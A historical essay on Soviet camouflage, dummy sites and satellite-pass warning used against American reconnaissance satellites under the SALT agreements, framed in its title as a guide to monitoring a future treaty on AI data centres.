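# Soviet camouflage and deception against reconnaissance satellites under SALT, and what it implies for monitoring AI data centres

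## What American satellites could see and what SALT forbade hiding

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over long-range nuclear weapons. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and led to two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a treaty on defences against ballistic missiles, and the other was a five-year freeze on launchers for offensive ones. Neither provided for inspectors. Each government would check the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the negotiators called "national technical means". The Soviet armed forces routinely practised hiding from such equipment. A treaty limiting AI data centres (the buildings that house specialised chips for training and running AI models) would meet the same difficulty if its parties kept inspectors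 out. The Soviet record offers some evidence on which kinds of hiding work against satellite cameras.

### Film from orbit

CORONA, the first American photographic satellite programme, had its first success in August 1960. Its satellites sent their exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, the early satellites orbited for about a day before releasing their film, which could then take several more days to reach photo-interpreters in Washington. The pictures covered huge areas and showed large objects such as buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks, though often without technical detail.

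The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, used GAMBIT, first launched in 1963, to take detailed photographs. These were roughly as good as those from the U-2 spy plane, but they covered only a small number of chosen targets. Analysts used them to calculate, for example, a missile's range or the load a bomber could carry. Because analysts used CORONA to search for sites and GAMBIT to examine them closely, a site that looked unremarkable in a coarse CORONA picture was less likely to be photographed in detail.

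The NRO designed HEXAGON, which entered service in June 1971, to combine GAMBIT's resolution with CORONA's area coverage. It carried four film capsules and sent down about one a week. The Nixon administration had cancelled it in the spring of 1969 to save money, but Nixon reversed the decision after Roland Inlow, a CIA official who had helped to plan for SALT, wrote a series of papers pointing out that the American proposals all relied on HEXAGON's search photography.

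The satellites recorded on film, so analysts got nothing new from a satellite between capsules, and nothing at all from that type of satellite between missions. At the start of the talks, the NRO planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. Its planners also costed a worst case for treaty monitoring, with six of each, at an additional $96 million for the HEXAGONs and $48 million for the GAMBITs. The extra HEXAGONs would photograph built-up areas twice every six months to search for mobile anti-missile launchers. Even under this plan, a given town would be photographed for that purpose only about once a quarter, leaving plenty of time to drive a vehicle into a shed or finish a piece of work under a cover. The schedule also had little slack. In May 1972 the committee that set photographic priorities looked for a fallback in case the next HEXAGON, due in June, failed or slipped. Its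 best option was to bring a GAMBIT forward from August to July.

The first KENNEN satellite, also known as the KH-11, went up in December 1976. It used an electronic sensor instead of film and sent its pictures to the ground by radio, which cut the wait between taking a picture and reading it from days or weeks to near real time. It could also keep photographing without running out of film. Its coverage was still not continuous, because a satellite in low orbit can see any one place for only minutes on each pass. Its path is also predictable, and the Soviet Union later used such predictions to warn its units of overpasses.

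American analysts had great faith in this photography well before HEXAGON flew. In 1968 they reported without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in the past year, reasoning that CORONA would have shown them. The people who ran the satellites were more cautious. One NRO officer wrote in 1971, according to The Space Review, that the office's main concern in the government's SALT studies had been "to moderate the patent optimism regarding verification". The optimism was reasonable for large fixed installations, but much less so for anything mobile or for what was inside a missile. To learn what was inside, the Americans relied instead on intercepting the radio signals that missiles sent to the ground during test flights.

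### Maskirovka

The usual English translation of the Russian word *maskirovka*, "camouflage", is too narrow. Beaumont (1982), in *Maskirovka*, a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes a doctrine that covers every kind of deception. It includes concealment with nets, foliage, paint, smoke, darkness or bad weather. Soviet manuals gave equal attention to imitation, meaning dummy equipment and installations; one Soviet writer, Shchedrov, held that the main aim was to convince an enemy that troops were where they were not. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* also listed disinformation, the planting of false reports and messages. The doctrine also covered the control of emissions, which meant suppressing, altering or faking the heat, light, sound, radio and radar signals that equipment gives off. These methods overlap in practice. A convincing dummy has to give off heat, and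 Beaumont notes that designers had built dummies that emitted heat, light and electromagnetic energy to deceive modern sensors.

Soviet theorists applied the doctrine to single units (tactical), large operations, and whole wars (strategic). They thought larger deceptions depended on smaller ones, because an army cannot hide its preparations if its battalions are careless. They also insisted that a deception be plausible, fitting both Soviet doctrine and what the enemy already expected to see. And they wanted the effort to be continuous. This last principle causes foreign analysts the most trouble, because if units cover their equipment every day as a matter of discipline, a cover is weak evidence that anything special lies beneath it.

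Beaumont's examples of how well Soviet deception worked come mostly from the Second World War. From August 1944 to April 1945, in what he calls Operation Scherhorn, Soviet intelligence used a captured German lieutenant-colonel to persuade the German High Command that some 2,500 of its men were fighting their way home through the Soviet rear. The Germans dropped supplies, agents and radio operators to this nonexistent force. The camouflage of Moscow in 1941 was less successful. Soviet crews altered building façades and the apparent layout of routes, but the Germans saw through the work because the crews could not move the river or change the city's basic plan. Decoy fires and dummy aircraft did more to weaken the night raids.

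Much of this testimony comes from German veterans, who had some reason to credit their enemy with unusual cunning. It also concerns armies that could move at night and dig in by morning, whereas a missile silo (a hardened underground tube from which a missile is fired) is fixed in place, like the river at Moscow. Still, the NRO regarded maskirovka as a current practice. In August 1972 Major General Lew Allen, who ran its West Coast office, wrote of the Soviets' "increasing use of techniques to avoid satellite detection" and of their success in controlling the emissions of one air-defence radar.

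### What the 1972 agreements limited

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend two areas against ballistic missiles, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per country. The treaty also banned anti-missile systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

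Its companion, the Interim Agreement (1972), dealt with offensive missiles. The parties agreed not to start building any more fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. They could replace old missiles with new ones, but they could not convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. They also agreed that the dimensions of a silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Separate ceilings applied to submarines and their missiles. In its letter submitting both agreements to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) put the number of American ICBM launchers at 1,054 and the Soviet number, operational and under construction, at "about 1,618". The Soviet figure was an American estimate. Analysts had to keep counting silos from above to monitor the freeze, and had to measure them to monitor the limit on dimensions.

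The SALT negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles, in effect choosing something satellites could monitor. Sidney Graybeal, a former American SALT official, explained the choice in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He told the senators that around 1966 American thinking had moved from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, which were easier for American technical means to monitor. A satellite could photograph a silo, which is a large hole with a good deal of construction around it, but not a missile stored in a warehouse.

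Mobile launchers were hard to count by satellite, and the Interim Agreement left them out. The American delegation had wanted an explicit ban, but withdrew the proposal six days before the signing. Instead, it unilaterally declared that it would consider the deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. It was doubtful how far this declaration bound the Soviet Union, and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger later acknowledged the same doubt about American unilateral statements in general.

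Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, a RAND Corporation paper, traced the absence of inspectors back to 1946. For more than two decades the United States had insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union had usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. From 1965, some American officials argued that satellites could replace inspectors in monitoring launchers. By the summer of 1968 the United States was privately ready to accept an agreement on those terms, but it kept asking for inspectors in public until 1970, when the Soviet Union flatly refused to discuss them further. By then, according to the Department of State's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

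The Soviet Union had more secrecy to give up than the United States. Graybeal described secrecy as a national asset to the Soviets, who expected something in return for giving it up. Perry, quoting the journalist John Newhouse, added that inspectors would have brought Moscow little, since the United States concealed little of what it did.

### Three clauses and an exemption

Article V of the Interim Agreement and Article XII of the ABM Treaty set out the verification rules in almost identical words. Under the first clause of each, the parties use the national technical means at their disposal, consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". Neither text defines those means. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), an internal memorandum written two months before the signing, Major Harold Coyle recorded that the delegations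 had never specifically discussed what the means were. This suited the US government, which did not officially admit to flying reconnaissance satellites. But Coyle noted speculation that, without an agreed statement that current practices were legal, the Soviets might one day challenge the satellites or the American listening posts in third countries.

The second clause forbids each party to interfere with the other's national technical means. The Department of State said, for example, that this would prohibit interference with a satellite in orbit.

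Most of the later disputes concern the third clause, which forbids either party to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". The clause covers only concealment that is deliberate, impedes verification, and hides something relevant to compliance with the agreement. Hiding a tank regiment under nets was allowed, because the agreements did not limit tanks. The clause also does not require either party to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

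The idea behind the exemption dates from at least December 1970, seventeen months before the signing. When the third round of talks closed that month, the Americans recorded an implied understanding that there would be no deliberate concealment departing from established building practices. The test was whether a practice was new, so Soviet shipyards could keep fitting out submarines under a roof if they had always done so. But neither agreement lists the practices that counted as current in May 1972, so any complaint about a cover could turn into an argument about what the other side had been doing years earlier. Both governments found this when they objected to covers over each other's silos. The American delegation evidently expected some of this. On 20 May it made another unilateral statement, headed "Covered Facilities", stressing that Article V applied to the fitting out and berthing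 of submarines. Perry called the exemption a "grandfather clause" and reported an American perception, by 1977, that the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of it.

Perry thought the United States accepted such loose wording because its policy rested on a few linked assumptions. American technical means could produce conclusive evidence of a violation, no Soviet build-up could stay hidden long enough to threaten the strategic balance, and Moscow would not seriously try to cheat as long as it believed both. He was uneasy about how much depended on the first two. He thought a government could conceal most of the work of developing and deploying a new strategic weapon, except for the last stages, operational testing and training, and he doubted that the certainty of eventual discovery was much of a deterrent. A government whose new weapon was discovered when already partly deployed might gain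 as much as one that was never found out. That seems right, and it makes the delays of film-return photography more serious than they first appear.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a permanent US-Soviet body where each side could raise questions about compliance, including situations that "may be considered ambiguous". The commission also worked out procedures for dismantling weapons, and the Interim Agreement used it too. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and a staff of advisers, and up to 1979 they held all their meetings in Geneva. The commission could not inspect anything or compel an answer. Each side provided information "on a voluntary basis", so one would describe what its satellites had detected and the other would either explain it or decline to answer.

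The commission met in private, and its regulations barred it from publishing its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Robert Buchheim, then the American commissioner, told the Senate committee that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid, but conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal, his predecessor, said that the commissioners could raise an ambiguous case without outsiders immediately assuming a violation. Both men were defending an institution they had run, but their evidence does show that it was used regularly. By August 1979 it had held fifteen sessions, and the United States had brought eight compliance issues to it.

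That hearing took place because the Senate was considering a successor to the Interim Agreement. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev had signed *SALT II* (1979) in Vienna on 18 June. Under the treaty, the SCC would maintain an agreed database of each side's strategic weapons, so the Americans would no longer have to rely only on their own estimate of the Soviet total. The commission would also consider cases of unintended obstruction of verification. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it.

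## Two secret Soviet articles on camouflaging missile and air-defence sites, 1961 and 1966

The Soviet Missile Troops, which ran the country's strategic missiles, printed rules for hiding missile sites in September 1961, eight years before the SALT talks opened. In 1966 an air-defence general described how his service was trying to hide its own sites. Both texts were secret, and the CIA obtained them.

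The first article reached American officials in April 1962 as a CIA translation, *Some Problems of Camouflaging Primary Siting Areas of Missile Troops* (1962), from the Missile Troops' top-secret *Information Bulletin*. Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet officer, supplied it. According to a later CIA history, he began reporting to the agency and to British intelligence in April 1961. He photographed thousands of pages before the Soviet authorities caught him in 1962. Parkinson (1972), writing for other intelligence officers in *Penkovskiy's Legacy and Strategic Research*, credits the *Bulletin* with giving the CIA its first view of the organisation of Soviet missile units and their chain of command. The *Bulletin* also gave Washington a list of what Soviet officers thought would reveal a site.

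The *Bulletin* was an official publication for generals and for officers from battalion commander upwards. Its rules, which appear in the CIA's *Introductory Remarks and Tables of Contents* (1962), barred articles by individual authors and articles meant for discussion. Lieutenant General V. Sozinov, who served as chief of staff of the Moscow Air Defence District, wrote the second article for the secret edition of *Military Thought*, a Ministry of Defence journal that went down to division commanders. The CIA circulated a translation, *Problems of Camouflaging the Air Defense Forces of the Country* (1974), eight years after the original. Sozinov's article is better evidence of what was going wrong than the *Bulletin* article, because he gave opinions and made complaints.

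### What gave a missile site away

The *Bulletin* articles, written before there was a treaty to evade, argued that no launch site could survive modern weapons once the enemy knew its coordinates. Intercontinental missiles could not move. Units with intermediate-range missiles could, but even they would fire their first salvoes from sites built in peacetime. The force's usefulness in a war therefore depended on its camouflage.

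The Soviets already took satellites seriously. They knew that the first American reconnaissance satellites flew at heights of 480 to 650 kilometres and that two had already returned their capsules. They also believed that American heat sensors could locate a heat source from 600 kilometres or more if the Americans knew roughly where to look, though they may have overestimated the sensors.

They expected an enemy to notice launch pads in photographs by their fixed number and standard shape. A dense network of branching roads would surround the pads, with many dead ends and wide turns, presumably for long missile trailers. New cuttings through the forest would mark the routes of fences and high-voltage lines, and barracks or a small town would stand nearby. The writers also listed large buildings (above ground or partly buried), the builders' plants and yards, and bulky equipment left in view.

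Radar would detect some of the same things, especially concrete pads, new settlements and storehouses with vertical metal gates. The Soviet estimate of its range was 50 to 70 kilometres for massed vehicles at a launch site and 30 to 50 for a missile unit on an open road. Satellites orbit much higher than that, so the radar threat came mainly from aircraft. Heat sensors would detect bonfires and industrial fires during construction, and later the hot metal pipes and chimneys of the site's boilers and diesel generators.

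Most items on these lists are things a crew could not do without at any large installation in a forest: roads, electricity, heating and housing. Very few relate to the missile itself, which the crew could keep in a shed.

### Paint, plastic sheet and false trees

The *Bulletin*'s first principle was to use the terrain, and to add technical camouflage only where trees and folds in the ground fell short. Paint, the simplest addition, was to go on all the main structures, in colours that matched the background or imitated its natural patches. The diameter of the painted patches was to be 5*D*/3400, or *D*/680, where *D* is the observer's distance. For an aircraft 10 kilometres away, this gives patches about 15 metres across. For a satellite at 480 kilometres, it gives patches of about 700 metres, far wider than any building on the site. The rule corresponds to an angle of about five arcminutes,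 which suggests that it was meant for the naked eye; a camera with a long lens picks out much smaller patches from the same height. The *Bulletin* acknowledged that paint "cannot conceal the installation, but only assist in doing so".

They favoured artificial cover, meaning screens on a frame of thick wire and tree trunks. The best material was green polyvinyl chloride sheet, which was durable. Soldiers would stretch out a wire net, cut the sheet into 15 by 20 centimetre pieces, and wire each piece to the net separately, with a small stone or chip of wood in the middle to hold it firm. The finished screen could be no more than 30 to 35 percent transparent.

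Dummy treetops worked in a similar way. They were wire frames hung with plastic garlands, set at least 3 to 4 metres above the surface they hid. A concrete pad of 100 square metres needed 8 to 10 treetops of 7 square metres each, or about 20 smaller ones of 3.2 square metres. The larger ones total 56 to 70 square metres and the smaller ones about 64, so at least 30 percent of the pad was left uncovered even if none overlapped. The treetops were evidently meant to break up the hard outline of the concrete so that it resembled thin woodland.

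A missile standing on its pad was the hardest thing to hide. One proposal was a horizontal cover 6 to 8 metres above the ground, which would slide 5 to 6 metres apart from the centre as the crew raised the missile. Garlands would make the part of the missile above the cover look like a clump of trees. Lightning rods and boiler chimneys could pass for single tall trees in the same way.

After construction, the crews were to plant over whatever they could. Vegetation was rated the most effective protection against cameras, radar and heat sensors, and it was long-lasting. Turf and sown grass could change the look of the ground. Nothing grows on a launch pad or a road, so the crews would have to use portable trees in tubs there.

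Dummy haystacks, woodpiles and buildings could also stand on the pads and access roads, and a hollow dummy could cover a piece of equipment completely. According to the article, a dummy also needed the activity typical of whatever it represented. A false warehouse, for instance, would need vehicles coming and going. A companion article from the same issue, the CIA's *The Organization of Combat Support of a Regiment Equipped with Strategic Missiles* (1962), applied the idea to a whole site, which a regiment might disguise as a timber works, a food-industry plant or a fuel depot. A timber works would explain clearings, new roads and heavy lorries in the middle of a forest.

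### Sheet and labour for a whole force

The *Bulletin* estimated that one missile battalion's siting area needed 3 to 4 tons of plastic sheet. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives some idea of how many such areas there were. It is dated 21 September 1961, two days after the issue went to press, and reports that intelligence agencies had firmly identified about 50 fixed sites for medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union, with about 200 launch pads. The agencies estimated the true total there at about 75 sites and 300 pads, including sites under construction.

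Assuming one battalion per site, the whole western belt would have needed 225 to 300 tons of sheet, a trivial amount for an industrial state. The 300 pads would have needed 2,400 to 3,000 of the larger treetops if each pad was no bigger than the *Bulletin*'s example.

The screens would, however, take a lot of labour. One piece of sheet covers 0.03 square metres, and the *Bulletin* allowed 1 to 2 square metres of sheet for each square metre of screen. A wire-net screen over the example pad would take between about 3,300 and 6,700 pieces, each tied on by hand. Screens of that size over 300 pads would take one to two million, not counting the roads, fuel tanks and storehouses. The cover also had to change with the seasons, because green plastic would not hide a site in snow. The writers conceded that camouflaging a site would require more money, labour and time, but they gave no figure.

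### Radar, heat and the building site

Against radar, the *Bulletin* recommended siting the pads in clearings or at the edges of woods, among trees 12 to 20 metres high. Metal doors were to have absorbent coverings to weaken their radar echo, or mats of straw, dry twigs or fresh fir branches if the coverings ran out. To make the surrounding area harder to map by radar, the *Bulletin* advised building 50 to 60 kilometres from landmarks such as lakes and bridges, since a bomber crew could find a hidden site by measuring from them. Where landmarks existed, it proposed using corner reflectors, metal shapes that send a radar beam straight back to its source. Groups of 10 to 12 would mask a stretch of water, and others would create false objects to confuse the radar image of a town or railway station.

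The measures against heat sensors were mostly matters of discipline, such as banning bonfires and putting screens of sheet iron, timber or thick cloth around welding and bitumen plants. At a working site, crews were to shield the exhaust pipes, and builders were to use brick or concrete chimneys instead of metal ones. These measures make the surfaces cooler, but the same amount of heat still leaves the site. The recommendations also included decoy heat sources.

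They thought camouflage took the most work during construction, because the ground was torn up and full of machinery. Crews should put up permanent overhead cover as soon as they had cleared the trees, before construction began, so that it would serve for the life of the site. If assembly work made this impossible, they should put it up immediately after assembly. Workers' housing and supply depots should be at least 2 to 3 kilometres away. Crews had to build the roads first, camouflaging the dead ends as they went, and other materials should arrive only when the roads were complete. Anything recognisable, such as fuel tanks or the half-arches of a missile store, should travel at night or under covers. The site's future commander was responsible for all this and had to force the construction organisations to comply.

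According to the CIA's companion translation, local camouflage loses its purpose unless it fits a plan for the surrounding territory. Even a perfect false forest over a launch pad is little help if an unexplained road leads straight to it.

### Sozinov on roads and dummy positions

Roads were also Sozinov's main worry. He called them the chief revealing feature of every large air-defence installation and reported that units could hide only individual stretches. Attempts to hide longer ones were, as a rule, "not yet producing positive results". He recommended joining new roads to the existing network, with as few forks, crossroads and dead ends as possible. A road that appears to lead nowhere can show someone studying a photograph where a pad is, even if the pad itself is hidden.

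This made planning more important than nets. Sozinov wanted camouflage specialists on the commissions that chose sites, and he wanted builders to have camouflage instructions before work started. He also wanted a legal rule that no new installation could enter service until its camouflage was complete, probably because some were entering service without it.

Radars and radio sets can be detected whenever they transmit, and his service, the air-defence troops, had to use theirs every day to guard Soviet airspace and to train. He proposed restricting transmissions while a satellite was overhead and laid out a timetable for warning the units. But he admitted that such restrictions made new equipment harder to operate and ultimately reduced combat readiness.

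Where a site's outline was too sharp to disguise, Sozinov proposed dummy positions. The real site remained just as visible, but an enemy who found every position still would not know which ones were real, so the overall layout of the defences stayed hidden. In the *Bulletin*, too, the General Staff and the Missile Troops' headquarters were responsible for false missile sites, using specially assigned troops, while the regiments camouflaged their own sites with nets and trees.

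Sozinov called for dummy positions far enough from the real one that a nuclear strike on one would not destroy the other. Builders should prepare both at the same time, presumably so that an enemy could not identify the dummy as the later addition. Special groups would maintain the dummy positions and simulate the movement of people and vehicles there during satellite passes. Obsolete radars would transmit from the dummy positions while modern radars elsewhere stopped transmitting.

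Inflatable models of equipment were standard issue, but Sozinov advised holding them back until war threatened, because they were expensive to deploy and somebody on the ground might recognise them as fakes. However, a model that appeared only in a crisis could make an analyst suspicious if older pictures of the same field didn't show it.

Cheaper methods also had drawbacks. Paint was the most common, but factories delivered equipment in a single shade of green, and repainting it in several colours every summer and winter was "quite expensive". Smoke could hide an airfield or a radar, but it also hindered the troops using them, so he would keep it mainly for important structures and rear installations.

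He complained most sharply about the camouflage equipment. Designers had not allowed enough for future weapons or better reconnaissance, so several new models became obsolete soon after the forces adopted them. The forces also used too many types, which complicated supply and repair. American satellites were improving over the same years, so a net that worked against one camera might do little against its successor.

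### Instructions and practice

Both articles mostly describe what officers should do. The *Bulletin*'s 1961 guidance contains almost no evidence that any missile unit had done these things. The exceptions are a favourable trial of the plastic-and-wire covers at a research institute and a remark that construction experience favoured making the future commander responsible. The companion article lists periodic checks of a site from the air, with cameras and radar, among the staff's duties, but gives no figure for how many sites passed.

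Sozinov reported that photographs from Soviet check flights showed good results where units used the terrain skilfully and added standard or improvised materials. He also said that repair specialists had built better substitute antennas, which reduced stray signals during training. The failures he described are more convincing than the successes, because the failed attempts to hide long roads show that somebody had at least tried. Even these call for some caution, since a general who wants better equipment has a reason to dwell on the faults of what he has.

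The American estimate of September 1961 is a limited outside check. Analysts had found three basic layouts at the medium-range sites, and all closely resembled launch areas at the Kapustin Yar test range. The *Bulletin* warned that standard layouts like these could give a site away. The State Department text also notes that woods hid the sites from observers on the ground and that there were anti-aircraft missiles nearby. The missiles suggest a further reason for hiding air-defence positions, since finding them could lead an observer to whatever they guarded.

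Camouflage had therefore failed, or had never been used, at about 50 sites. But the building programme in the west had been running for about three years by then, so work on most of these sites must have begun before the *Bulletin* published its guidance. They are evidence of earlier habits, and we can't use them to judge whether officers later followed the article.

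## Hiding on schedule: Soviet warning of satellite passes

A unit that knows when a satellite will pass can do without nets and false trees most of the time. These have to stay up all day, whereas the unit only has to push a missile trailer into a shed or switch off a radar for a few minutes. Soviet air-defence officers had worked out a timetable for such warnings by 1966. Ten years later, American analysts believed that a warning system covered the whole Soviet Union.

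### Predicting a pass

Gravity alone determines a satellite's path for most of its flight, so once radars have measured its position and speed, trackers can calculate where it will be for several days ahead. They have to keep measuring, because the thin upper air drags on a low satellite, which sinks slightly and runs ahead of its predicted time, and because the operators can fire a small engine to change the orbit. Small errors do little harm, though. At 55 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Moscow, the Earth's rotation carries the ground only about 16 kilometres in a minute, so a satellite that arrives a minute early still passes close to the predicted line, and the unit only has to take cover a little sooner.

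A satellite about 280 kilometres up circles the Earth in 90 minutes, or 16 times a day. During each circuit the Earth turns beneath it by 360/16 = 22.5 degrees, or about 2,500 kilometres at the equator. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so at 55 degrees north, successive daylight tracks across the Soviet Union are 2,500 × cos 55°, or about 1,400 kilometres, apart. The satellite also crosses the same latitude on the other half of each circuit, but usually at night, when an ordinary camera is useless.

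The satellite can photograph a site between two tracks only if the camera's swath, the width of the strip it covers, is wide enough to reach it. *Breakout* (1976), a two-part RAND draft by Harris and Perry on the risk of a sudden Soviet build-up, gives HEXAGON's swath as 300 miles, which is about 480 kilometres, or 560 if they meant nautical miles. At that width, a day's tracks would cover between a third and two-fifths of the ground at 55 degrees north.

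If the orbit took exactly 90 minutes, the satellite would retrace the same strips every day and never photograph the rest. Operators can avoid this by choosing a slightly different period, such as 88.2 minutes. The satellite then makes 16⅓ circuits a day, so its tracks shift each day by a third of the gap between neighbouring tracks, and the strips from three days just about cover the whole gap. A site comes within the camera's range in daylight once every three days. Daily coverage is possible only in the far north, where the tracks run closer together, although Perry wrote that HEXAGON surveyed most of the Soviet Union daily.

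A camera that looked straight down at a narrower strip, 15 kilometres wide, would take much longer to fill the same gap, about 96 days. How often GAMBIT, the close-up satellite, revisited a site depended on how far to the side its operators could point the camera and on what analysts had asked for.

Cloud reduced the number of useful passes further. Perry put the average cloud cover over the Soviet Union at 60 percent. If HEXAGON passed within range one day in three and the sky was clear 40 percent of the time, a vehicle standing in the open for a day had about a 13 percent chance of being photographed. A construction site that stayed visible for a month would have ten passes. If the weather on each were independent, the chance of cloud on all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1 percent. The true figure is higher because cloudy weather lasts for weeks. A crew that knows the timetable can cut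 the vehicle's 13 percent chance to nearly zero by putting it under a roof for a few minutes every third day, but knowing the timetable hardly changes the odds for the construction site.

### Three days' notice

In the 1966 article where he complained about roads and camouflage equipment, the air-defence general Sozinov also set out a timetable for warning units of satellite passes. He assumed that a tracking service would watch space continuously and could forecast a pass several days ahead. The command post of an air-defence formation, such as the Moscow district, would receive the forecast up to three days before a satellite crossed its territory. Its staff would process the forecast and pass it on so that large units (roughly, divisions) had it two days ahead and the units under them at least one day ahead.

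The warning would give the satellite's altitude and list the points in the unit's area that it would pass directly over, with the date and time for each. Duty officers would plot these on boards, globes and maps. From the track and altitude, they could also estimate how far to either side the satellite could observe.

The troops' next steps depended on the type of satellite. For one with a camera, they were to cover their equipment and restrict the movement of people and vehicles. For one that collected radio and radar signals, unit commanders were to shut down every radar and ultra-shortwave transmitter that was not performing a combat task. They were also to cut back or postpone servicing and checks that involved transmitting, and to keep new models from transmitting at all. The radar troops still had to watch the sky, so they would use mainly obsolete sets until the satellite had gone.

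Radio silence was the more disruptive precaution. A listening satellite can work in the dark and is not limited to a narrow strip of ground, and at an altitude of 280 kilometres it can stay above a unit's horizon for up to eight minutes. At 55 degrees north, one such satellite in a near-polar orbit comes above the horizon about five times a day, for a total of roughly half an hour. Several would interrupt a radar's work for hours a day, which helps to explain why Sozinov exempted sets on combat duty and still worried about readiness.

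Sozinov based his lead times on his staff's calculations and wrote of what command posts "must" receive, but he gave no figures for how often warnings arrived on time. He also seems to have been unsure which American satellites he was hiding from. He named Samos as the type that took photographs, with a resolution of 1 to 2 metres, but Perry says the United States had abandoned all the photographic Samos programmes as failures by 1965. Sozinov may have used the name loosely for any American military satellite with a camera. The mistake would have mattered little to a unit in the field if the trackers had the right orbit and knew the satellite carried a camera.

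### OMEGA

Sozinov wanted a single camouflage system for all the armed services. In the first part of *Breakout*, Harris reported that the Soviet Union had activated something like it between 1969 and 1971. He called it OMEGA and described it as a nationwide system for controlling emissions and for "observation security", meaning protection against being seen. By 1974, he wrote, its planners were coordinating concealment at widely separated places. Units shielded the transport of strategic missiles and the signs of submarine construction at around the same time, which suggests that they shared a schedule.

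When the first HEXAGON satellite was launched in June 1971, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, made a special effort to monitor the Soviet reaction. According to the head of the agency's S Group, OMEGA's operators entered the satellite's basic mission and swath width into the warning system "without delay", and their conversations suggested that they had known about the satellite beforehand. Harris suspected that the Soviets had learned of it by intercepting telephone calls. The companies that built American satellites discussed their work over commercial lines, many of which ran through microwave links that Soviet listeners could intercept.

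*Breakout* should be read with caution. RAND prepared it for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the government released it only in June 2025. Its preface calls it a preliminary draft that had not gone through RAND's usual editing and peer review. Harris had left notes in the text to add more evidence, and he was still waiting for a joint intelligence report on Soviet deception. His source for the HEXAGON story was a single official. That official's group also studied the security of American communications, so he had a professional interest in a story about careless telephone calls. The link between the intercepted emissions orders and OMEGA was only what analysts "now believed" in 1976.

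The second part, by Robert Perry, argues instead that the Soviets had probably not understood in 1970 how good the newest American satellites were. Their own photographic satellites lagged by five to seven years, and Soviet negotiators showed no sign of knowing what American cameras could do. Perry's RAND paper, published in 1977, repeats some of these arguments. The two accounts are compatible if OMEGA's operators knew how wide a strip HEXAGON photographed but not how small an object it could show. They could tell units when to hide from the width alone, but would have needed some idea of the resolution to judge whether a cover would work.

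Few Americans were studying the problem. The NSA began systematically collecting evidence of Soviet deception around 1971, after intercepting orders for the emissions programme. In 1973 the head of the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed the satellite pictures, assigned one interpreter to the subject. By late 1976 both agencies had moved their specialists to other work. Harris observed that analysts had found more deception wherever they looked for it, but had looked only occasionally. He regarded the known cases as a minimum, since nobody can count the successful concealments.

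He also counted OMEGA among the existing practices that the SALT agreements allowed to continue, because it was running before May 1972. That stretches an exemption meant for construction and overhaul work. He argued more convincingly that a warning broke no rule if it helped a unit hide something the agreements did not limit.

The United States also timed secret work to avoid satellite passes. Wilson (1978) called this standard procedure for both governments in a *Washington Post* article, *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*. His example was the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The crew waited until Soviet satellites had passed out of camera range before lowering a cable through the opening in the hull.

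### Exchanging orbits

By the mid-1970s Soviet trackers could tell the two American film satellites apart by their orbits. Perry gives the usual inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator, as 97 degrees for HEXAGON and 116 for GAMBIT. The National Reconnaissance Office twice swapped these inclinations. The first swap apparently worked. A GAMBIT in what looked like a HEXAGON orbit photographed equipment and activities that the Soviets had previously hidden from GAMBIT satellites.

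This is good evidence that the concealment depended on timing, because a change of orbit would have made no difference to equipment kept under permanent cover. It also shows that the units had been hiding equipment selectively. HEXAGON's pictures had a resolution of about 75 centimetres, while the best American satellite photographs reached about 15, so a crew might reasonably leave a vehicle outside for HEXAGON and bring it in for the sharper camera. According to Perry, from 1975 the trackers readily recognised both types of satellite, and units went back to leaving some items visible to HEXAGON while concealing or removing them for GAMBIT. An analyst could compare the two sets of pictures to find the items that disappeared only for GAMBIT, which were presumably worth a closer look.

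The Soviets also had longer gaps to use, because GAMBIT and HEXAGON satellites were not always in orbit. Perry expected GAMBIT to spend about 120 days in orbit each year from 1977, and HEXAGON about 180. In the years just before his forecast, there had been a total of 60 to 90 days a year when neither was in orbit, scattered through the year in short periods. A unit that could wait for one of these periods did not need to time its activity between passes.

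Harris wanted the United States to make its satellites harder to hide from. He recommended that officials choosing new satellites consider how easily an enemy could identify their purpose and detect a pattern in their coverage, and whether operators could vary that pattern. He also wanted officials to mislead the Soviets about which satellite did what, so that units would hide from the wrong one. Early in each mission, he advised, analysts should compare the new pictures with those from earlier missions to look for signs of deception.

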